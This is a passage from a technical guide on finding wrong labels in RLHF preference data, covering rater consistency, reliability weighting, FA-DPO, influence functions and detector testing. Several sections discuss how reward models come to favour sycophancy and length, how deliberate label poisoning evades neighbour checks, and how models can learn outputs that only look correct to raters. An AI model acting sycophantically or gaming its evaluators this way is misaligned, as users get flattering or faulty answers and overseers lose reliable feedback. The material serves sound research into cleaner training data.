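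Four of the seven pairs selected by embedding similarity were not equivalent, which may be the most useful finding for a neighbour check. A rater who labels such neighbours differently may be responding to a real difference. This is another reason to ask again before changing a label that conflicts only with the rater's own record.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also divided the PluriHarms raters by how consistent they were. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

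The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements, but the scale could also explain the result. A rater who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look more reliable whether or not they read more carefully. Some majorities are also so close that removing raters at random would change them. The 18.6% is therefore best compared with the share of verdicts that would change after removing the same number of raters at random.

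Removing inconsistent raters can still discard a real difference of opinion, because someone who uses the scale erratically may also be more tolerant of risky questions. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a team couldn't use them to screen raters in advance.

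The researchers point out that consistency tests also cannot detect when raters interpret a question differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", and both will pass every repeat test.

### Asking raters to review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, used written explanations to separate errors from valid differences. Their raters decided whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither. The VariErr procedure has two rounds:

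1. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could give an item more than one label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own. For each one, they judged whether it made sense for its label.

A label counts as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. This definition suits corrupted labels well because the raters who gave the label decide whether it was a mistake.

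One text said that preprinted newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement said they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that explanation. The text gives only a minimum, so it doesn't rule out $5. Two of the other three raters accepted the explanation, so a majority vote of those three would have kept a label that the original rater had withdrawn.

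Raters upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels across all items, 129 (14.7%) were errors. After removing them, the items still averaged 1.5 valid labels each, so much of the original disagreement remained. The 14.7% isn't a typical error rate, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues sampled items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Seeing other people's explanations may also have persuaded some raters to abandon a reasonable minority view, though hiding names should have reduced social pressure.

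The researchers then tested how well detectors could rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision summarises the whole ranking and would be 100% if every error ranked above every correct label.

| Basis for the ranking | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 14.7 |
| Metadata archaeology | 17.7% | 18.3 |
| Datamaps | 22.8% | 23.7 |
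| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Number of 100 crowd workers who chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| Number of the four raters who chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
| Number of times other raters accepted its explanations | 46.5% | 47 |

Datamaps flags labels that a model gives a low average probability during training. Metadata archaeology compares how each label's loss changes during training with how the loss changes for the 20 most similar labels, using some known errors as a guide. Neither method did much better than chance.

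Most false flags came from genuine disagreement. Among GPT-4's top 100 labels, 46 were errors and at most 11 were correct labels on items with a single valid answer. The other 43 or more were valid labels on items with several valid answers. For the two training-based methods, such labels made up roughly half of the top 100.

Counting how many of the four raters gave each label worked well partly because of how the researchers defined an error. A label given by one rater is an error if that rater withdraws it, but a label given by two is an error only if both withdraw it. If each rater withdrew 11.4% of labels independently, the error rate would be 11.4% for labels given by one rater and 1.3% for labels given by two. Ranking by this count, with Datamaps breaking ties, raised average precision to 50.4%, the best result in the study. This count isn't available in preference datasets with only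 one rater per pair.

VariErr did not test preference pairs, but its procedure would transfer easily. A rater would choose a response, write a one-sentence reason, and review that reason a month later alongside other raters' reasons. The main obstacle is the time this takes. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all four raters. A team could reserve the procedure for labels that conflict with other raters' labels but not with the rater's own, since the two-way check does not show whether these reflect a preference or a repeated misunderstanding.

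### How much of a rater's record is needed

The two-way check assumes that raters have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a classifier to predict which of the four VariErr raters had given a label and explanation. They trained it on 250 items and tested it on the other 250. They also removed the component of each explanation's embedding that lay along the item's embedding, to reduce the influence of the subject matter.

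The classifier identified the right rater from a single answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged 50 answers from the same rater, so individual habits are much easier to detect across many answers than in one.

This supports looking at several of a rater's labels before treating one as out of character. But the classifier could also use writing style, such as the length of the explanations or how often a rater wrote "might". Preference labels contain no such clues, so 50 of them would probably identify a rater less reliably. A rater's recognisable habits may also come from misreading the task rather than from their preferences.

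Chen and colleagues then train language models to imitate each rater. They teach the model to prefer the target rater's answer over another rater's answer to the same item, but treat the other answer as valid but less typical of the target. By default, they compare only answers with the same label, so the model has to learn the difference from the explanations.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

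Another approach gives each rater a reliability score and weights their labels accordingly. Cao and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that here alternates between estimating whether each label is correct and updating the model. An earlier version of the paper called the method LCPO.

Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and η the rater's reliability, meaning the probability that their labels are correct. Training repeats three steps:

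1. Estimate the probability that each label is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
2. Train the language model on the recorded choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w.
3. Set each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice, the method makes a partial update after each small batch.

Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.2. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the label still counts in favour of the recorded choice. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27 and training pushes the model towards the other choice.

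The method assumes that each pair has one correct preference, so it will treat a consistent minority as unreliable. Imagine a model that gives the popular response a probability of 0.9 on every pair. A rater who likes long answers chooses the popular response on 60% of pairs and the other response on 40%, and never makes a mistake. If the model stays fixed, the algorithm settles on the reliability that best explains that 60%:

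0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.6, so η = 0.625

It would give the same score to a rater who shares the model's preferences but flips 37.5% of their labels at random. Each dissenting label from the rater who likes long answers then gets a w of 0.16, so training mostly pushes the model towards the response that rater rejected.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. The proof also assumes a single set of true preferences, so it doesn't help with a minority whose preferences differ. In a test that used GPT-4o's labels as the reference, the estimates closely followed the amount of synthetic noise the researchers had added, but nobody in the test had a different preference.

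In their test on MultiPref, which used real raters, the method found a large group with high reliability and gave less weight to labels from a smaller number. The trained models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. A language model judges the responses on this benchmark, so a higher score means closer agreement with that judge's standard. Scores could rise because training ignored careless raters or because it ignored people whose tastes differ from the judge's.

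The main experiments provide even less evidence about individual raters. Their datasets had no rater identities, so the researchers treated every label as coming from one virtual rater.

A team can investigate the raters with low scores by fitting a small reward model to half of each person's labels and testing it on the other half. In the example, the model could learn that one rater likes long answers and predict most of that rater's labels. A model fitted to the rater who flips 37.5% of labels at random would be right about 60% of the time at best. The test needs enough labels per rater, and a rater who consistently misread the instructions would still appear to have a preference.

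### Learning what each rater prefers

Methods for personalising language models represent each rater's preferences instead of scoring their reliability. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from recommendation systems. It builds a graph with one type of edge between raters and the responses they preferred, and another between raters and the responses they rejected. A neural network then passes information along the edges, so that raters who liked the same responses get similar embeddings. Two raters can influence each other's embeddings even if they never labelled the same pair, if other raters and responses connect them.

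The researchers tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated raters. In one version, half the raters prioritised helpfulness and half prioritised honesty, and each rater labelled eight pairs. In another, the raters were split into four equal groups with different priorities, and each rater labelled 16 pairs.

| Reward model, Gemma-2B | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for all raters | 61.8% | 56.2% |
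| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| CoPL with rater embeddings learned without the graph | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| Separate models, with each rater's group known | 64.5% | 61.5% |

The shared model did worse on contested pairs than its overall accuracy suggests. With two groups, it was right on 74.5% of the pairs on which the groups agreed, but only 49.9% of those on which they disagreed, which is no better than guessing. Choi and colleagues report that CoPL came close to the separate models on the contested pairs.

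CoPL is therefore much less likely to mistake a consistent minority for noise, if the minority is large enough to form its own group in the graph. The experiment can't show how large that is, because its groups were all the same size. If only 2% of raters shared a preference and each gave eight labels, the graph might connect them mainly to people who disagree with them. CoPL places a new rater by averaging the embeddings of existing raters whose predicted choices best fit the new rater's labels, so someone with an unusual preference may end up near the closest common one.

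A team could use the method, though it was not designed to find errors, for a learned version of the two-way check. The team would predict each label twice, once with the rater's own embedding and once with a shared model. A label that contradicts only the shared model's prediction is probably disagreement, and one that contradicts both predictions is suspect. The team should leave the label out of the graph when predicting it, because otherwise its edge pulls the rater's embedding towards fitting that label. With only eight labels per rater, one mistaken label can still noticeably change the embedding used to check the other seven.

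Raters who share a misunderstanding would also get similar embeddings, and CoPL would learn to predict their mistakes. Before concluding that a group of similar raters holds a minority preference, the team should ask some of those raters to explain their choices.

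## Errors that similar examples share

A neighbour vote finds isolated mistakes because a wrong label contradicts the correct labels around it. But many mistakes occur across groups of similar examples. If raters reward length, flattery or confident falsehood throughout a region of the embedding space, the wrong labels there agree with one another, and the detector flags the few correct ones.

### When most of a neighbourhood is wrong

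Suppose 1,000 comparisons each pair a short, correct explanation with a long one that has a serious mistake near the end. An attentive rater would choose the short one every time. But many raters skim and take length as a sign of care, so 70% of the recorded labels favour the long explanation. Suppose also that the embedding is perfect, so all of a comparison's neighbours share its true answer.

A team flags every label that matches four or fewer of its ten nearest neighbours' labels. Each neighbour's label is wrong with probability 0.7, so a wrong label matches seven neighbours on average and a correct one matches three. If the neighbours' labels are independent, the rule flags about 33 of the 700 wrong labels and 255 of the 300 correct ones.

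| | Before | After reversing the flagged labels | After deleting the flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 700 | 922 | 667 |
| Correct labels | 300 | 78 | 45 |
| Share wrong | 70% | 92% | 94% |

More neighbours make this worse. A majority vote among 51 labels would choose the long explanation 99.9% of the time. A better embedding wouldn't help, because the neighbours already match perfectly. Smoothness penalties and partial transport have the same problem.

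The neighbour-based estimate of the flip rate does not reveal the problem either. With a true flip rate of 70%, two neighbouring labels agree with probability a = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The formula (1 − √(2a − 1))/2 then gives a flip rate of 30%, because rates of 30% and 70% produce the same agreement and the formula always returns the smaller one.

The damage may not show up in dataset-wide figures. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons belong to a dataset of 10,000, and the other 9,000 contain 1,300 scattered errors, so the overall flip rate is 20%. Reversing the flagged labels fixes nearly all of the scattered errors and leaves about 940 wrong labels in total. The overall error rate falls by more than half, but 98% of the remaining errors train the reward model to prefer longer explanations.

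### How raters come to share a mistake

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such mistakes among the common sources of error in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent wrong answers. It recommends length-controlled evaluation for the first, and fact-checking and expert labels for the second.

Working conditions could also bias raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change which responses raters reward. If stress shifts most judgements the same way, averaging them won't remove the shift, even when raters work independently. The paper presents the effect of stress as a hypothesis and has no data of its own.

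The evidence is stronger for flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. They pair responses that agree with the user with responses that correct the mistake. For each pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. The bias on a prompt is the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the reward model gives agreement a higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive.

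Because the formula averages log odds, a few decisive judgements can outweigh many mild ones. If agreement wins 60% of the time on each of nine pairs but only 2% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative, so the reward model scores correction higher.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They also had a language model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. With more responses to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others. Optimising for reward therefore strengthens a consistent error in the reward model.

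This bias favours responses that agree with the user, so whether it looks smooth depends on the embedding. Two users with opposite false beliefs about vaccines would produce opposite labels, which look like noise if the embedding captures only the topic. If the embedding captures whether a response agrees with the user, the wrong labels look smooth because they all favour agreement.

The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF this way, from raters' own conversations. Nobody has tested the conjecture by comparing labels from prompt writers with labels from other people.

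### Modelling the flip probability with FA-DPO

Errors like these are instance-dependent noise, because their probability varies with the content of the comparison. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that most methods for noisy labels instead assume a fixed error rate for each class. A neighbour vote can still work under instance-dependent noise. If the flip rate is 5% on easy comparisons and 35% on hard ones, correct labels are still the majority in every neighbourhood. The vote fails where the local flip rate exceeds one half, which can happen even when the average rate is low.

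Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each preference pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO), assumes that labelling has two stages. A rater first forms a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, then something such as distraction may reverse the label. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the label and ε is the pair's flip probability, the probability of the recorded label is

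(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A logistic regression predicts ε from three kinds of feature:

- **Length**, because long responses are tiring to compare.
- **Perplexity**, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, because people may find such text hard to follow.
- **Reward margin**, because a small difference suggests a close comparison.

For each kind, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change ε.

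The table shows what happens when the model gives the recorded winner a 20% chance of being the true preference. The last column is the weight of the training step towards the recorded winner.

| Flip probability ε | Probability that the label is flipped | Weight towards the recorded winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 94% | −0.14 |

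When ε exceeds one half, the weight becomes negative and training favours the rejected response. FA-DPO could therefore do something a neighbour vote cannot, which is to reverse the labels of a whole region if it learned that most of them were wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated errors. They built a random flip model from the same kinds of feature and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. They then measured how often the trained models ranked clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly:

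| Language model | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 78.5% |

FA-DPO did slightly better with 40% of labels reversed than with 20%, which suggests that the simulated errors were easy to recognise. When the researchers made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, its estimated flip probabilities still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones, so length must have explained most of the errors. Real mistakes may not depend so closely on a feature that the method measures.

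### Telling a smooth preference from a smooth error

The formula for the recorded label has an awkward symmetry. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves it unchanged. When 70% of labels favour the long explanation, at least three accounts fit equally well:

| Share of attentive raters who would prefer the long explanation | Flip rate | Labels favouring the long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
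| 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 70% | 0% | 70% |

The last row covers minority preferences. The first two rows differ on which response is better, so the team has to add an assumption.

The usual assumption is that fewer than half of the labels in each neighbourhood are wrong. This rules out the first row, even though that row is the true account in the worked example.

Another option is to assume that some feature, such as length, affects raters' mistakes but not quality. The team could then treat any preference for longer explanations as bias and subtract it. But length sometimes does matter, as when a medical answer needs a warning. Someone has to decide how much of the preference is legitimate, because the labels can't show it.

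A team could also model what raters can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy. The adjustment depends on a good estimate of what raters know.

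FA-DPO relies on an already accurate model. Its main theorem shows that training on flipped labels gives the same result as training on clean ones if the flip probabilities are right and none equals one half. A second theorem shows that the method can learn those probabilities if the preference model already predicts the true preferences, so each theorem assumes what the other is meant to provide. The extended version of the paper, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), acknowledges elsewhere that the true reward is generally unknown. Its proof also excludes exact ties.

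FA-DPO starts with a warm-up stage, which fits the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training. This works if the language model learns the true preference before it learns the errors. On the HH_Golden dataset with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it, compared with 83.5% for ordinary DPO. HH_Golden is a favourable case because its chosen and rejected responses come from distinct sources and are easy to tell apart. If the language model learned early on to reward length, FA-DPO would treat the short explanations' wins as flipped labels.

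### Influence functions and trusted pairs

Trusted labels can replace some of these assumptions. CleanRM uses them to estimate error rates. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) score each training label by its effect on a trusted validation set.

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a preference label i, the score is

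influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on label i, the direction in parameter space that increases that loss fastest. The vector g is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted pairs. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse relates extra weight on one label to the resulting change in the model. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs, so the label is suspect.

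With a linear reward, this is closely related to the neighbour vote. The gradient for a label is a negative multiple of its oriented vector z. Ignoring H, the influence of label i is therefore

−Σ c_i c_v (z_i·z_v)

where the sum runs over the trusted pairs v, and each c is the probability that the model gives to the response the label rejects. The product z_i·z_v also decides whether a neighbour supports a label. The difference is that only trusted pairs vote here, and the ones that the model gets wrong count most. In the worked example, trusted labels for the short explanations would contradict the 700 wrong labels, however many neighbours support them.

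The calculation is harder for a large language model. Each gradient in the experiment had 42 million entries, so storing 100,000 of them would take about 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to about 65,000 entries while roughly preserving the products between gradients. This reduced the storage to 24.4 gigabytes and made the method about 2.5 times as fast as DataInf, the approximation it builds on.

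#### The planted biases

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. For the length experiment, they took 20% of the pairs and reversed any label that favoured the shorter response, which changed 6.56% of all labels. For the sycophancy experiment, two language models rated how flattering each response was. The researchers then reversed labels that favoured the less flattering response by a small margin, changing 4.17%.

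They also built a validation set for each bias from separate HH-RLHF pairs. One contained 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and the other contained 171 in which it was less sycophantic. Both sets kept the original crowd labels, which are trustworthy only in that the rater did not choose the longer response in the first set or the more sycophantic one in the second.

The table gives the AUC (or AUROC) for ranking reversed labels above the others, where guessing gives 0.5.

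| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted pairs | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low model confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a training pair lies from the validation pairs rather than counting votes, so its low score doesn't test the neighbour methods described earlier. Influence scores also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers asked to pick the more helpful response. At the same rate of false flags, influence scores caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

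A detector with an AUC of 0.8 still produces many false flags when errors are rare. At the threshold that caught 80% of the length reversals, the detector flagged 33.6% of the other labels. In 15,000 pairs, it would flag about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 others, so about one flag in seven would be correct. For sycophancy, about one in 16 would be. Some of the apparent false flags may be errors that were already in HH-RLHF.

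Min and colleagues checked this possibility by running the detector on the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels.

| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, most suspicious | 55 | 36 | 9 |
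| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The detector clearly finds more disputed labels than random sampling does. But reversing the top 100 flagged labels for length would correct 47 and make 38 wrong, so the flags are better used to choose labels for review.

#### What the choice of trusted pairs decides

When the researchers used validation pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, meaning the detector ranked the reversed labels among the least suspicious. The trusted validation set determines which labels the detector treats as errors, so a set in which the shorter response always wins will also make correct labels that favour longer responses look suspicious.

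The effect is visible in the retrained models. Reversing the most suspicious 9.84% of labels raised accuracy on pairs with short winners from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it on pairs with long winners from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%. Neither the original reward model nor the retrained one did better than guessing, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the correction improves a working reward model.

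A trusted set for label auditing should therefore include both pairs won by short responses and pairs won by long ones, in proportion to how often each is the better response. The set can be small, because detection stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the pairs should resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied, the AUC for length was only 0.620.

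Even a few trusted labels can resolve an ambiguity that neighbouring examples can't. Suppose careful reviewers judge ten random comparisons from the group of 1,000 and find that seven of the original labels are wrong. If the flip rate were 30%, this would happen only about 1% of the time. The reviewers' judgements help because their errors don't come from the same source as those in the original labels, so ten more raters who skim couldn't replace them.

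Trusted labels can also help correct the raters. Min and colleagues gave a simulated expert and non-expert different weights for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then used influence scores from the expert's 432 pairs to adjust the non-expert's weights, and their agreement rose by 15.8% from about 73%. The simulated non-expert adjusted perfectly to every score, which a person couldn't do.

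### Deliberate poisoning

Someone may also corrupt labels on purpose. If the corrupted labels are scattered, they look like random errors, and a neighbour vote can catch much of the corruption. Coordinated corruption is harder to detect because neighbouring examples can have wrong labels that agree with each other. Even a tiny fraction of the dataset can be a majority in a sparse region, so a low overall flip rate is weak evidence that the labels in every region are reliable.

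Trusted pairs from the affected region would contradict the wrong labels there, but a random sample may contain no pairs from that region. Records of who supplied each label, and when, provide evidence that doesn't depend on whether the labels agree with one another. A region deserves a separate review if its labels are consistent and nearly all come from one source.

### When the model knows more than its raters

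Trusted labels require someone who can tell which response is better. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, includes a problem called "systematic human error". It arises when the model is more expert at the task than the people judging it and any AI assistants helping them. For example, a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will work.

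An attentive rater may prefer a faulty program, just as they may prefer the wrong drug dose. The resulting label isn't corrupted, because it records what the rater preferred, but training on it teaches the model to write programs that look right, whether or not they work. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover, so the label can still be wrong about which program is better.

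The agenda asks which ways of collecting judgements would reduce such errors. It poses questions and reports no results, but the worked example suggests which proposals depend on errors being independent:

- **Pooling several raters** helps when most of them are right. If each of eleven raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing the faulty program, the majority will choose it 92% of the time.
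- **Weighting labels by confidence** helps if raters feel less sure when they are wrong. A fluent false answer may make them more sure.
- **Discussion before rating** could let one person who has found the fault convince the others, which a vote can't do.
- **AI assistance** could point out faults that people miss. AISI asks whether raters would ignore the advice or follow it slavishly.
- **Debate** would have one copy of the model point out the flaws in another copy's argument. In earlier experiments with human debaters, dishonest ones could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

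When a team can check quality directly, it can make trusted pairs without relying on raters' impressions. It can run the program, look up the drug dose or follow a proof line by line, then use the results to score labels on similar comparisons. This is much harder for a long-term business plan or a novel research argument, because the consequences may take years to appear. Until then, even the experts who supply the trusted labels may make the same mistake as the raters.

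## Testing a detector and acting on the labels it flags

How a team should handle the labels a detector flags depends mainly on precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Recall, the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, determines how many errors remain. The team can measure both by planting errors in the data, or by having people judge a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs without seeing the recorded labels.

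### Planting known errors

In the first test, the team reverses some labels, runs the detector and counts how many of the reversed labels it flags. Before running the detector, the team has to retrain any network that learns from the labels, because a network trained before the reversal would have learned the original answers.

Errors already in the data distort a test that counts how many flags fall on deliberately reversed labels. If 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels and a team reverses 1,000 of the 10,000 labels at random, about 100 of the reversals correct wrong labels, and 1,800 labels are now wrong. A detector that flags 80% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones produces 1,850 flags, of which 1,440 are correct. But only 725 of the flags are on labels the team reversed, so the test gives a precision of 39% when the true figure is 78%.

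Planting errors only among trusted pairs avoids this problem, because the team knows the correct label for every pair it scores. With 400 trusted pairs and a 10% flip rate, each run has only 40 planted errors, so the team should repeat the test with a different random set of flipped labels each time.

Precision also depends on how many errors the team plants. The same detector would have a precision of 91% if 40% of labels were wrong, 64% if 10% were wrong and 33% if 3% were wrong. Papers often highlight results with 40% of labels flipped, where precision is much higher than it would be on cleaner data.

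### Why random flips are easier to find

Randomly reversing labels spreads errors evenly over clear and close comparisons, but raters probably make more mistakes on close ones. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 clear pairs and 5,000 close pairs. On clear pairs, a detector flags 95% of wrong labels and 1% of right ones. On close pairs, it flags 30% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones.

| | Random flips | Flips mostly on close pairs |
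|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on clear pairs | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong labels on close pairs | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 625 | 365 |
| Right labels flagged | 495 | 459 |
| Recall | 62.5% | 36.5% |
| Precision | 56% | 44% |

The detector and the flip rate are the same in both columns, but recall falls by two fifths.

Random flips also leave out the mistakes that raters share, which a neighbour vote can miss completely. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested detectors on labels that came from simple rules, such as labelling any film review containing "pleasant" as positive. They consider the resulting errors more realistic than random flips. Reviews that such a rule gets wrong share a word, so an embedding may place them close together, with the same wrong label.

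A team should therefore plant several kinds of error and report the results separately:

- random reversals
- reversals on pairs with a small reward margin
- reversals of pairs that the shorter response won, as in Min and colleagues' length experiment
- reversals of all of one rater's labels on one topic

### Reviewing labels blind

Planted errors can't show how many real errors a detector finds, so the team asks reviewers to rejudge random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs, mixed together. Reviewers see each pair's two responses in random order, without the recorded label or the flag.

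Hiding the label matters because people readily accept a wrong one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose between responses from HH-RLHF and explain some of their choices. On four of each worker's 20 comparisons, the explanation page showed the response the worker had rejected, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. Failing to notice such a swap is known as choice blindness. In 42 cases, they justified the choice with details from the response they had rejected.

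In another 69 cases, the explanation fitted the response the worker had really chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Workers would probably have noticed the switch more often if they had seen the two responses side by side while explaining their choice. Still, if a platform records the wrong response, showing raters the recorded winner and asking for a reason is a poor way to find the mistake.

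*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful template for the review. The researchers divided HH-RLHF into four groups according to how many reward models agreed with each label, and drew 40 pairs from each group. Three annotators judged every pair and explained their answers. They could say that both responses were good or both were bad, so they didn't have to invent a preference. A team copying this design should call the responses A and B to hide which one the original rater chose.

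Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels. Reviewers check a sample from each group and find errors in 140 of 200 flagged labels and 10 of 300 unflagged ones. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives an estimated 700 errors among the flagged labels and 300 among the other 9,000, so precision and recall are both about 70%.

The recall estimate is much less certain because it depends on only ten unflagged errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged pairs runs from about 1.8% to 6.0%, so the detector could have missed 164 to 542 errors, and recall could be between 56% and 81%. If the team needs to know what the detector misses, extra reviewing time is therefore better spent on unflagged pairs.

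### False flags by group

A detector with good overall precision can still seriously harm one group. The team should calculate each group's false-flag rate, which is the share of its correct labels that the detector flags. A group can be a topic, a language, a type of prompt or a set of raters with similar preferences.

In the example, the detector wrongly flags 300 of 9,000 correct labels, or 3.3%. Suppose 900 of the correct labels come from raters who prefer long answers, and 200 of the 300 wrongly flagged labels are theirs. Deleting every flagged label would then remove 22% of these raters' correct labels, compared with 1.2% of everyone else's.

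Chibane and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ordinary classification. They used 19 text and tabular datasets to test detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence in each recorded label. The classifiers were less confident about rare classes, so the detectors removed examples of those classes disproportionately often. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the five messages that one detector ranked as most suspicious were all labelled spam, and three of those labels were correct.

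Calibrating the classifier first removed most of this imbalance. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The researchers fitted a curve to held-out examples to convert the original confidence into a more accurate one. A few dozen examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. Clean examples worked best, but noisy ones did no significant harm.

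The benefit of filtering was measured by the performance of a new classifier trained on the filtered data, rather than by precision or recall. Removing an equal share of every class is wrong if one class contains more errors than the others.

Calibration has to work differently on preference pairs because shuffling the responses makes "first" and "second" equally common, so there is no rare class. If a single model supplies the scores, an increasing calibration curve that treats both responses alike helps the team choose a threshold but doesn't change how the labels rank by suspicion. To correct an imbalance between topics or raters, the team needs a separate curve for each group, with enough trusted pairs in each.

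### Detectors that do not use neighbours

Like influence functions, several other detectors need no neighbour search. They flag a label when a trained model finds it unlikely.

#### Hölder-DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO in which a label loses its influence when the model strongly contradicts it. In ordinary DPO, a label's influence on the model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. According to the paper's analysis, Hölder-DPO multiplies this influence by p^γ, with γ usually set to 2. At p = 0.05 and γ = 2, the influence drops from 0.95 to about 0.002.

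After training, the method estimates the flip rate and flags that share of the labels, starting with the lowest p. The researchers' formula for the estimate simplifies to

flip rate = 1 − mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ))

The formula would give the exact flip rate if every flipped label had p = 0 and all the others had the same positive p. But it attributes any spread in p to flipped labels. Suppose no labels are flipped, half the pairs are clear with p = 0.95, and half are exact ties with p = 0.5. With γ = 2, the estimated flip rate is 15%.

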